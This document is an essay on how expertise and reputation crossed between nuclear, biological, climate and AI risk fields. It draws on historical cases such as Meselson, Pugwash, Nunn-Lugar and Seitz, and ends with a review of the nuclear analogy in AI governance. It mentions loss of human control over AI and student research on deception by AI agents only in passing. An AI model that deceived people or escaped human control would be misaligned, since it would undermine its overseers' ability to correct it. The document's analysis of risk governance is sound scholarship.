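# Spillovers of expertise and credibility between existential-risk communities

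## What a spillover between risk fields is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appear on most lists of both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's classification, which lists nuclear weapons, biological threats and unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) alongside natural disasters, environmental damage and unknown future dangers.

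Each of these dangers has a risk field, made up of the researchers, officials, advocates and funders who work on it. People in one field often affect how another field handles its problem. For example, arms-control veterans advise on AI treaties, and retired defence officials sign statements about AI more capable than any human.

### The three fields

The nuclear field is the oldest and the most official. Physicists, diplomats, former officers, inspectors and campaigners work to prevent the use, spread and theft of nuclear weapons, some of them inside governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency, others in think tanks and charities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, worked with the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center to bring former senior officials from both US parties into a task force on proliferation (NTI, 2026). Ploughshares, a foundation that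 funds nuclear work, lists grantees ranging from analysts of US launch authority at the Federation of American Scientists to a Quaker lobby group (*Our Grantees*). Much of the daily work is concrete. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), for example, covers inspectors' access to Iranian sites and repairs to the damaged shelter at Chornobyl. Money has been a problem for two decades. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* says that large foundations, including Ford, withdrew in the first decade of the century.

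In the biological field, microbiologists, epidemiologists, public-health doctors and security analysts try to prevent pandemics, whether from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. They work in health ministries, universities, laboratories and security policy. A treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, but it has no inspectorate, and what inspectors would have to find is small. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), the astrophysicist Martin Rees contrasts a nuclear weapons programme, which outsiders can detect, with a lone person making a pathogen in a lab.

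The AI field is the youngest, and its members disagree about what it covers. One simple definition of AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that this definition doesn't fit well with how AI safety researchers and organisations describe their own work. The part of the field relevant here tries to prevent catastrophes, mainly those caused by misuse of powerful models or loss of human control over them. Its members are computer scientists and policy researchers at AI companies, universities, non-profits and a few government institutes. Those most worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

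### Definition and channels

A spillover is an effect that work, people or reputation in one risk field (the source field) has on another (the receiving field). It can be unintended, and it does not have to be beneficial. Its channel is the route it takes, which can be policy knowledge, people or endorsement.

Policy knowledge crosses between fields when researchers who draft AI agreements study how arms inspectors handle verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. People move between fields when, for example, an AI company hires a weapons scientist to test what information its model would give someone trying to build a bomb. The scientist brings career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts and reputation that a person can carry to a later job. Endorsements can cross too, as when Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of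 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. His signature carried weight because of the office he had held, since he is not an authority on machine learning.

The sociologists Meyer and Whittier studied this kind of effect in *Social Movement Spillover* (1994), which examined how the women's movement had changed US peace activism in the 1980s, much of which opposed nuclear weapons. They found that feminism had influenced the peace movement's arguments, tactics, leadership and ways of organising. They traced this influence to coalitions between organisations, overlapping communities, activists who belonged to both movements, and changes in the political environment that the women's movement had already won. The first three routes depend on people who know each other, which is a reason to look at careers as well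 as texts.

That case study covered one pair of movements, and the choice of pair matters. Ring-Ramirez and Earl, in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, complain that nearly all the methods in this literature start with movements the researcher already expects to influence each other. The complaint applies with some force to nuclear weapons and AI, which people pair because the resemblance is striking. Aviation safety or banking supervision may have influenced AI policy just as much, but a study of the nuclear link alone could not show whether either has.

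Economists use the word more narrowly, for knowledge that one firm or industry produces and another uses without paying its full value. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, wrote the knowledge that industry i borrows as a weighted sum:

borrowed knowledge of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Kⱼ

Here Kⱼ is the stock of knowledge in industry j, and wᵢⱼ is the fraction of it that industry i manages to use. That fraction presumably shrinks as the distance between the two industries grows. Among risk fields, the nuclear field plainly has a large K, with eighty years of treaties, inspections and near misses, and the argument is about w, the fraction that other fields can use. Griliches admitted that distance is very hard to define, and asked whether leather is closer to food or to textiles. It is no easier to say whether AI is closer to nuclear weapons or to biology, and the answer probably differs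 between designing a treaty and stopping a single malicious user.

Griliches also separated true spillovers, meaning ideas that one research team takes from another's results, from a measurement problem that resembles them. A bank that buys ever better computers at falling prices becomes more productive without learning anything from computer research. Makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments may buy little from each other but still learn a great deal from each other's work. So contact between two fields, or money passing between them, is poor evidence that knowledge has moved. The economic model also omits the possibility that an admiral's reputation, unlike an idea, might wear out when outsiders use it.

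### What nuclear work might do for other causes

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and have put much of both into AI risk. Aird (2022), writing from within the movement, asked in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* why its members might work on nuclear weapons. Some of the goals concern nuclear harm itself. Others are indirect benefits for different causes, typically AI and sometimes biology, and four of these involve possible spillovers out of the nuclear field.

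Career capital is the benefit to someone who gains experience in nuclear policy and later works on something else. Aird separates knowledge and skills from credibility and connections, because a job can provide either pair without the other.

Movement strengthening is the same benefit at the level of a group. A nuclear specialist can tell colleagues how a past negotiation went, introduce them to a national security adviser, or publicly back a proposal. The group may also gain standing because people know it does serious nuclear work. Aird had heard members talk of being seen as "the adults in the room". He also noted the possibility that alarmist messages about weapons had already damaged the movement's credibility with national security people.

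Translatable knowledge means research findings that help directly with another risk. Aird's examples include histories of nuclear arms races and of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. One reviewer of the draft doubted that a few more reports would add much to the huge amount of relevant writing, and thought people who knew both subjects were likelier to make the difference. If the reviewer is right, policy knowledge transfers poorly between fields unless people also move between them.

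Movement growth means that nuclear specialists, or a wider public, join because the movement visibly cares about nuclear war. Aird was wary of courting the wider public this way, since it could be, or look like, a bait-and-switch. A fifth indirect benefit, which he ranked last, was correcting the movement's own errors about nuclear risk.

Aird's list is a set of hypotheses. He drafted it in about three hours, called it a starting point, and offered no measurements, though two people told him that indirect benefits were a major argument for their organisations' nuclear work. He ranked reducing nuclear risk itself above career capital and movement strengthening, and ranked those two above translatable knowledge and movement growth.

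Aird himself worried that motivated reasoning could lead effective altruists to overrate the side benefits of nuclear risk work, since they were already interested in nuclear weapons for other reasons. He worried somewhat more that they would never compare nuclear risk with other training grounds, such as cybersecurity, lower-stakes AI issues, emerging-technology policy, international relations and perhaps climate change. Someone who leaves nuclear policy for AI and does well there shows that the move can work, but not that nuclear policy was better preparation than two years in cybersecurity would have been. That comparison matters to any argument for starting a career in nuclear risk.

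### Effects that only look like spillovers

Two fields can change together without either affecting the other, probably most often because they share a funder. In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge pooled $10.2 million for work on nuclear risk, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The consortium's call for proposals, published by Carnegie Corporation, also covers emerging technologies, and Longview makes grants on AI as well. If a donor like Longview raises its nuclear and AI budgets in the same year, publications in both fields will increase together, and some will share vocabulary because they came from the same call for proposals.

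Funders also shape who enters a field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes how Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has surveyed people in catastrophic-risk work about what led them into their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants.

A shared worry can have the same effect even when no money is involved. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI assistants could give far more people the skills to engineer a pathogen. Biologists and AI researchers can both react to that prospect in the same month and in similar words without having read each other's work.

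A claim of spillover is therefore a claim about what would have happened without the event or action in question (the counterfactual). A natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some people or organisations more than others, can help because comparing them can reveal cause and effect. One candidate is the end of the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme. Its final grants included $12.8 million for ten anchor organisations, according to an evaluation for the foundation, while other nuclear groups depended on it less or not at all. A researcher could use a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in departures for AI jobs at heavily dependent organisations with the change at the rest.

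Some subjects belong to two fields at once. The physicist Daniel Holz, who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, told Physics Today that the risks of AI are generally "AI plus something else". His first example was AI with nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order or withhold a launch. A paper on that subject has to cite nuclear specialists, so the citations show competence but are little evidence of whether nuclear thinking has affected the rest of AI policy. However, one of Aird's informants suggested that newcomers to AI and international security might begin with the nuclear overlap, because people currently find it more credible. If someone followed that advice and then moved on to other AI questions, that would be a real spillover from a joint subject.

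Outsiders also draw analogies to a risk field on their own. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. The phrase is powerful because the wartime bomb project is famous, and nobody needs a nuclear specialist to write it. Borrowing from a field should count as a spillover only if it draws on the field's work, not just its public image. A specialist need not be personally involved, since knowledge can pass through a printed article. For example, an AI treaty proposal that adapts an actual inspection procedure would count even if its drafter has never met an inspector.

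### Whether the fields are separate

The idea of a spillover assumes that the fields are distinct. Most research centres study a single risk, but Physics Today describes a handful that study several, including XLab and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. XLab's summer students have worked on nuclear winter, deterring Iran, monitoring wastewater for pandemics, and deception by AI agents. Holz's stated goal is a new discipline covering existential threats as a whole. If researchers on an AI project at such a centre pick up an idea from a nuclear project, it is not obvious that the idea has moved between fields.

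The most detailed argument for a single community concerns AI. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang began a study at Princeton in 2022 and published it in *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and to the study of existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

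Their method was qualitative. Ahmed says on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropy of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four sites where the community sustains itself. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists these as web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Forums and career advice bring people in and point them towards jobs, while forecasts, papers and prizes produce the claims that members discuss and build on. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that one aim was to understand when an insular group's ideas suddenly reach the media and policy. Some who took the fund's money, such as computer science professors buying time out of teaching, saw it as just another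 grant.

Ahmed is a critic of this community, and studying its forums and prizes cannot establish how many members hold each view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, found more opposition to the standard views than its author had expected, and a field split on many important questions. This is compatible with Ahmed's findings, because people who share funders, forums and a reading list can still disagree widely.

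This community's reading list ties it to the other risks. Ahmed names Ord's *The Precipice*, which discusses nuclear, biological and AI risk together, as part of its canon. On Overthink, Ahmed also relays the researcher Mollie Gleiberman's claim that pandemic and nuclear work belong to effective altruism's palatable public face, while more contestable ideas about AI form its core. If Gleiberman is right, some apparent spillovers from nuclear to AI work are one movement presenting itself in two ways, which is close to the bait-and-switch that Aird feared as an insider.

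That charge cannot apply to the whole nuclear field. An inspector in Vienna or a Quaker lobbyist in Washington may never have visited any of Ahmed's four sites, and most nuclear institutions are older than effective altruism. The fields are separate enough for spillovers to exist, though some people and centres belong to more than one. A retired arms negotiator who advises an AI institute brings expertise or credibility from one field to another. It is much less clear that this happens when a generalist who has read Ord since university moves from a nuclear grant to an AI grant from the same donor.

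## How nuclear specialists moved into biology, biological weapons and climate after 1945

People were moving between these fields decades before anyone spoke of existential risk. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, took up biology after the war, as did several others who had worked on weapons. His biology experiments didn't change how governments dealt with biological weapons, though. Moves between fields mattered for policy when people or organisations used their position in the nuclear field to influence how states handled another danger.

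### Meselson and the renunciation of 1969

In the summer of 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then busy with the nuclear test ban, hired Matthew Meselson, a 33-year-old Harvard biologist, on the recommendation of Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who advised the government. The agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, a subject about which he "knew absolutely nothing", as he recalled at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He asked for something closer to his training and switched to chemical and biological weapons. Primack and von Hippel's *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1974) gives the same sequence. In his 1969 testimony at a closed hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson described the assignment only as chemical and biological arms control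 and did not mention the nuclear work.

So Meselson was hardly a nuclear specialist, but the job gave him contacts and a way of arguing. His clearances gave him access to the CIA and to Fort Detrick, the Army's main centre for biological warfare research, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop making it. The United States already had a nuclear arsenal that few countries could afford to match, and a cheap alternative would help smaller states and terrorists most. American forces also didn't need germ weapons to deter a germ attack, because their other weapons could do that. Most of this reasoning concerns the nuclear balance, and it would have been familiar to anyone trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

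Meselson's report for the agency had no visible effect, and he came to think that people hadn't read it because it contained secret material. He later went public, planning a petition to President Johnson with Doty. He told Doty in a letter that the council of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the bomb project, had agreed to endorse the text and send it to members (Meselson 1966). More than 5,000 scientists signed the petition, including 17 Nobel laureates, seven of them physicists, but Johnson seems to have ignored it.

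Meselson's prospects improved when Richard Nixon made Henry Kissinger his national security adviser. Kissinger had made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear strategy, and he knew Meselson from Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, dates Kissinger's first exposure to serious thinking about biological arms control to May 1967. Meselson introduced him to the subject in Czechoslovakia, where Kissinger was attending a workshop on European security run by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists. Kissinger seems the most likely person here to have carried nuclear expertise into biological weapons policy, and Meselson, a biologist, briefed him.

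On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological warfare, along with the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 built on both decisions.

It is hard to say how much of this was Meselson's doing. By late 1969 Nixon had plenty of other reasons to act. An Army nerve gas test had killed some 6,000 sheep in Utah the year before, a Senate committee had voted to strip the money for offensive chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review. The build-up had happened under Kennedy and Johnson, so a Republican president could abandon it at little political risk. Primack and von Hippel, who write admiringly of Meselson, say he took no direct part in the review, though he circulated papers and helped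 organise a conference that summer. A recent history, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, says his friendship with Kissinger played a significant role, but it relies partly on Meselson's own account.

The evidence on toxins is better. Nixon could keep them all, keep only those that chemists could synthesise, or give them all up. Kissinger's paper favoured the second option, but Nixon chose the full ban, which Meselson had argued for in a memo. Meselson told Statecraft that, according to Kissinger, the passage that persuaded Nixon was about the president's credibility, not science. It quoted a question from a newspaper editorial about how he could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Meselson was recalling Kissinger's account half a century later, and the State Department had also wanted a full ban.

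A real veteran of the bomb project, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, had a clearer effect on chemical weapons that year. He had led the explosives work at Los Alamos. The Army was planning to send 27,000 tons of gas weapons across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic, and Kistiakowsky chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on the plan. The academy's president, Frederick Seitz, tried to choose the other members, but Kistiakowsky insisted on choosing them himself and picked Meselson as one of them. Two days after the panel published its report, the Army agreed to destroy the mustard gas and the nerve gas bombs on land. An earlier Army committee had recommended on-site disposal and its superiors had disregarded it, so the Army probably changed its plan because of the panel members' standing and the publicity around them.

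Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, argues that Nixon's renunciation helped lull Western governments into ignoring biological weapons elsewhere, as they closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. He also blames a habit of judging weapons by their explosive power. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union signed the Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

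### Organisations founded over the bomb

Pugwash grew out of a 1955 manifesto on nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. It is named after the Canadian village where 22 people met in July 1957, 15 of them physicists and only one a biologist. Russell had already warned Einstein in a letter that bacteriological warfare might soon be as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb (quoted in Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). In August 1959 Pugwash held a conference of 26 people on chemical and biological weapons. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), helped plan it and then led Pugwash's work on the subject for decades.

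Since the start of the cold war, no international conference had brought together scientists from East and West who understood the science behind biological weapons. The physicists could offer Pugwash as a meeting place because it had contacts on both sides and governments tolerated it.

Nuclear know-how was less useful. The 1959 conference concluded that inspecting for chemical and biological weapons would be "incomparably more difficult" than inspecting for atomic ones. Yet three years later a Pugwash working group agreed that the procedures planned for eliminating nuclear weapons would also work for biological ones. Perry Robinson, who worked with Pugwash for thirty years, expects readers to find that conclusion astonishing. He suggests that one reason Pugwash set up a separate biological study group in 1964 was to keep physicists' views from dominating.

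The biologists in that group found a better model in a Western European arms agency that was already inspecting laboratories under treaty. They planned a similar trial inspection scheme, and from 1966 the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute took on much of the work with Swedish public money. Sweden then proposed the talks on chemical and biological weapons that opened in Geneva in 1968.

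Pugwash's supporters disagree about how much credit it deserves for the Biological Weapons Convention. British Pugwash (2025) attributes the treaty to close cooperation between Pugwash, the WHO and Solly Zuckerman, who chaired a UN committee. The international organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, claims a useful background role in that treaty and several others. The more modest claim is more plausible, because governments concluded the treaty after Nixon had already acted and left out the inspections that Pugwash had been studying. Perry Robinson calls his conclusions tentative. Pugwash forbids participants to disclose who said what without consent, which may help them speak freely but makes their influence very hard to trace.

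Some specific effects are easier to document. Pugwash contacts helped Meselson get access to medical records from the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which he and colleagues later traced to a leak from a military plant. Pugwash also helped arrange the first visit by Western chemical weapons specialists to an East bloc chemical complex, in 1987. That year, the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby wrote in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* that the organisation had already begun to fade away. Its chemical and biological group is still active, and 75 people attended its online meeting in October 2025, according to The Trench's *Challenges to the BTWC and CWC*. Scientists have also copied the Pugwash format for dialogues on AI.

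The Federation of American Scientists had a similar history. Atomic scientists founded it in 1945, and its mailing list turned Meselson's letter into a mass petition. In the 1990s it hosted specialists who wanted to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and improve the reporting of epidemics. One result was ProMED-mail, an email service for outbreak reports that began in 1994 and carried one of the first international alerts about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, on 30 December 2019. Infectious-disease experts did the scientific work, and the Federation supplied an organisation and a respected name. Somebody else might well have started such a service as email spread, even without the Federation's help.

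Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. The magazine became well known for the Doomsday Clock, which its editors first put on the cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. For sixty years the Clock mainly represented nuclear danger. In January 2007 the Bulletin moved it from seven minutes to five and cited climate change as a main reason for the first time. The Bulletin later added biological threats and AI to its statements, and its January 2026 statement, which set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, covered all of these dangers. The Bulletin also recruited experts in the new subjects, and climate scientists such as Susan Solomon have sat on the board that sets the Clock.

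The Doomsday Clock now gets climate change and AI into the news every January, but there is little evidence that any government has changed a policy because of it. Widening its scope also made it harder to interpret. The Bulletin set it at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 because of the end of the Cold War and an arms treaty. That setting did not reflect carbon dioxide levels, so comparing it with the more recent 85 seconds makes little sense.

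### From warheads to pathogens

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Despite its name, the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act also covered chemical weapons. It led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, in which American contractors helped cut up missiles and bombers and blow up silos.

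The extension of the Pentagon's threat-reduction programme to biology depended partly on people already in the region. In 1994 Andrew Weber, an American diplomat in Kazakhstan, helped secretly remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a factory there. The next year the Kazakh government let him into Stepnogorsk, a plant the Soviet Union had built to make anthrax by the ton. The journalist David Hoffman describes both events in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The programme later paid to dismantle Stepnogorsk, and in 2002 an American team neutralised anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. The United States also paid former weapons biologists to do civilian research, as it was already doing for nuclear scientists.

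The biological work used the programme's existing budget and legal authority, and kept the same bargain, in which the Americans offered money and help in return for access. Demolishing an anthrax plant is fairly similar to blowing up a missile silo. The comparison is weaker for other biological work, because dangerous microbes live in nature and in hospital laboratories, so nobody can count them all and know when the work is finished. The programme's biological work therefore turned towards disease surveillance and laboratory safety, and from the late 2000s it spread to countries in Africa and Asia. By the early 2010s, it received the largest share of a budget that Congress had created to deal with warheads.

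This extension certainly happened, and the demolished plant is evidence of what it achieved, but its effect on the danger of a biological attack is much less certain. Congress's auditors warned in 2000 that American grants might help Russian institutes keep up the skills needed for weapons work, and Russia never opened its military biological sites. The Pentagon's involvement has also been awkward for the public-health side, because Russian officials have repeatedly described laboratories it funded in Georgia and Ukraine as weapons sites.

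Nunn left the Senate in 1997. In January 2001 he founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative with the broadcaster Ted Turner, who pledged $250 million. Margaret Hamburg, a physician and former New York City health commissioner, ran its biological programme from the first year. Her knowledge of disease complemented Nunn's political standing and experience of Cooperative Threat Reduction.

The best-known product of that programme is the Global Health Security Index, which the Initiative published with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It ranked the United States first for preparedness, a few months before Covid-19 killed very large numbers of Americans. An early study found that the scores did not predict how well rich countries coped with the pandemic. A later study, which adjusted for age and unreported deaths, found that better-prepared countries tended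 to lose fewer people.

In this case the link between the fields is clear, because the same two founders paid for the nuclear and the biological work. It is unclear whether similar biological work would have happened without them. After someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001, federal spending on biodefence rose several times over. With so much new money and alarm, other donors might have paid for such work within a year or two.

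### Physicists against climate science

Frederick Seitz, the academy president from the nerve gas affair, is a central figure in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. He and William Nierenberg, who later directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, had both worked on the Manhattan Project as young physicists. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, never designed bombs. In 1984 the three set up the George C. Marshall Institute to defend President Reagan's missile defence plan, which many other physicists thought unworkable. In 1989, as the Cold War ended, the Institute turned to climate with a report suggesting that the sun might explain much of the warming so far.

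Nierenberg knew the subject best of the three, since he had run a major centre of climate research and had chaired the academy's 1983 report on carbon dioxide. Seitz was a solid-state physicist. The three men mainly offered their titles, friends in Republican administrations and long practice at arguing about technical matters in public. Oreskes and Conway add that they had a political motive, because they had spent their careers opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Seitz had also advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its medical research grants, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the climate campaign copied the tobacco industry's method of stressing uncertainty.

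Members of the Institute briefed the first President Bush's White House. In 1996 Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that a chapter of the UN climate panel's new report had been altered after scientists had approved it. The chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, answered that he had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the rules required. Two years later Seitz wrote the covering letter for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. He signed it as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences, clearly using a reputation from one field to sway readers in another. The article that came with the petition looked so much like one from the academy's journal that the academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

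The effect on policy is less certain. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and oil, coal and car companies were lobbying hard, so the United States might have stayed out of Kyoto even if Seitz had never written about the climate.

The three men have had defenders. In 2010 Nierenberg's son Nicolas published a history of the 1983 report with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel. They were replying to a paper in which Oreskes, Conway and Matthew Shindell accused the elder Nierenberg, who chaired the committee, of playing down the danger. Nicolas Nierenberg and the Tschinkels argued that the report's calm conclusions were the consensus of the whole committee. Its members included Roger Revelle, an oceanographer who had done much to alert the public to warming, and Thomas Schelling, an economist famous for his work on nuclear deterrence,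 who wrote the chapter on policy. William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter of the Marshall Institute replied to Oreskes and Conway's book, arguing that it treated legitimate disagreement as deceit.

The son's article is the more useful reply, despite the family interest, because it deals specifically with the 1983 report and the people who wrote it, which makes it harder to attribute the report to one man's politics. But it doesn't discuss the petition or the *Wall Street Journal* article, which are the clearest examples of reputation being used in place of evidence.

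### What the cases share

In all these cases, reputation and access carried over between fields more easily than technical knowledge did. Pugwash could bring Soviet biologists to meetings, but its 1962 working group was wrong about how to inspect for germ weapons. Nunn could raise money for work on epidemics, but he needed a physician to run it. The moves that seem to have done some good left technical questions to people from the field being entered, such as Kaplan and Hamburg, whereas Seitz used his standing to overrule such people. A handful of famous cases cannot prove that leaving technical questions to them made the difference between help and harm, and historians may have overlooked moves that came to nothing.

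Personal acquaintance also mattered a great deal, including through lunches at Harvard and an embassy posting in Kazakhstan. Timing mattered too, because the collapse of the Soviet Union made it possible to dismantle both missile silos and anthrax plants. Some biological work would probably have followed even without a nuclear programme to extend.

Much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Meselson is the main source on his own memo, Perry Robinson wrote the history of a group he belonged to, and a son defended his father. The evidence of influence is best for the toxin decision, because Nixon had few options and rejected the one his adviser had recommended.

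## What AI policy takes from nuclear arms control

The Pugwash working group of 1962 wrongly assumed that procedures planned for nuclear weapons would also work for germ weapons. AI policy researchers now routinely attempt the same kind of transfer, reading about a treaty, an inspectorate or a failed negotiation and proposing something similar for AI. Many have never worked on nuclear weapons, so their knowledge of arms control often comes only from reading.

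### How a lesson reaches AI policy

People working on AI policy usually borrow from nuclear arms control in three steps. A specialist draws a general lesson from a nuclear case, someone matches the parts of that case to parts of AI, and someone checks whether the lesson still holds despite the differences.

During the test-ban talks of 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit suspicious sites, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026) argues in War on the Rocks that the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government could accept, rather than a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground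 tests.

Nuclear arms control shows that instruments can reduce doubt about compliance, but politicians decide how much doubt is tolerable. In AI, the equivalent of an underground test is a secret training run (the long computation that produces a new model), and the equivalent of a seismometer is whatever tool watches data centres. But a training run, unlike an explosion, does not shake the ground thousands of kilometres away. The stakes may also differ. One missed test would have taught Soviet designers a little more about their warheads, whereas some AI researchers fear that one missed training run could give a country a decisive lead. The general lesson still applies, but AI policymakers should not copy a figure like seven inspections a year.

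Newcomers to nuclear arms control find it hard to notice mistakes in the lessons drawn from it. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, told its podcast listeners that nuclear non-proliferation "happened largely because of technology", since rivals could not agree on limits until they could check them. It later corrected its description of CargoScan, an X-ray machine for missile containers, which it had called a joint project but which was American. The error was small, though a jointly built machine would have suited the argument better. Specialists also disagree with the broader claim. Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, say in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. CargoScan's history supports them, because American inspectors only began using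 it in 1990, almost two years after the treaty it served took effect.

An analogy with nuclear arms control can fail even when the history is accurate. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying containers big enough to hold a banned missile. It then describes a hypothetical agreement on what each country may do with its racks of computers. The inspectors were looking for a banned object, but the racks would be legal and only certain uses of them banned, which is much harder to detect from outside.

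Enthusiasts for the nuclear comparison skip the final check. Critics often just list differences between AI and nuclear weapons, such as that AI is software and that private companies build it, but a difference counts against a lesson only if the lesson depends on the feature that differs.

### What 43 works took from the nuclear age

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars have used the comparison. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, put it online in October 2025. It covers English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs. Hatz searched Scopus, Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for "artificial intelligence" combined with phrases such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", then followed up the reference lists of the works selected.

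Hatz's review covers 43 works that are mainly about AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or simply argued for extending existing law to military AI. These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they would tend to exclude a historian's study that concluded the analogy offered no recommendations. The count is therefore a poor guide to how often the analogy works. Hatz also does not try to show that any government acted on the lessons.

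Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, one of which is the early governance of a powerful technology. Writers in this area study the years around the first atomic bomb, and they agree more on which cases matter than on what lessons to draw. Katja Grace found that Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI developer could not count on having a lead over its rivals in which to do last-minute safety work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe thought secrecy could damage both deliberation and trust. Someone negotiating an AI agreement would also draw different advice from different accounts of why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons, including secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics, while Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress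 that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

Most scholars in the review reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has far more uses than a weapon does, but they do borrow strategic theory. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any state from seizing dominance through AI. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear rivalry with models of patent races, and found that investing in safety can increase danger if it encourages a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, and found that when the technology was complex, passing on information was not enough, because the two sides had to work closely together and trust each other with sensitive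 details.

The third area is international institutions, especially proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most writers who discuss this idea doubt that anyone could copy the agency directly. They cite the agency's trouble enforcing its rules, the speed of AI development, and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima.

The fourth area is domestic safety regulation. Its works are the most optimistic, and they draw mainly on nuclear power, not weapons. Akash Wasil and colleagues would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear regulators require of operators. Cristian Trout looks at how nuclear law assigns and insures liability for accidents.

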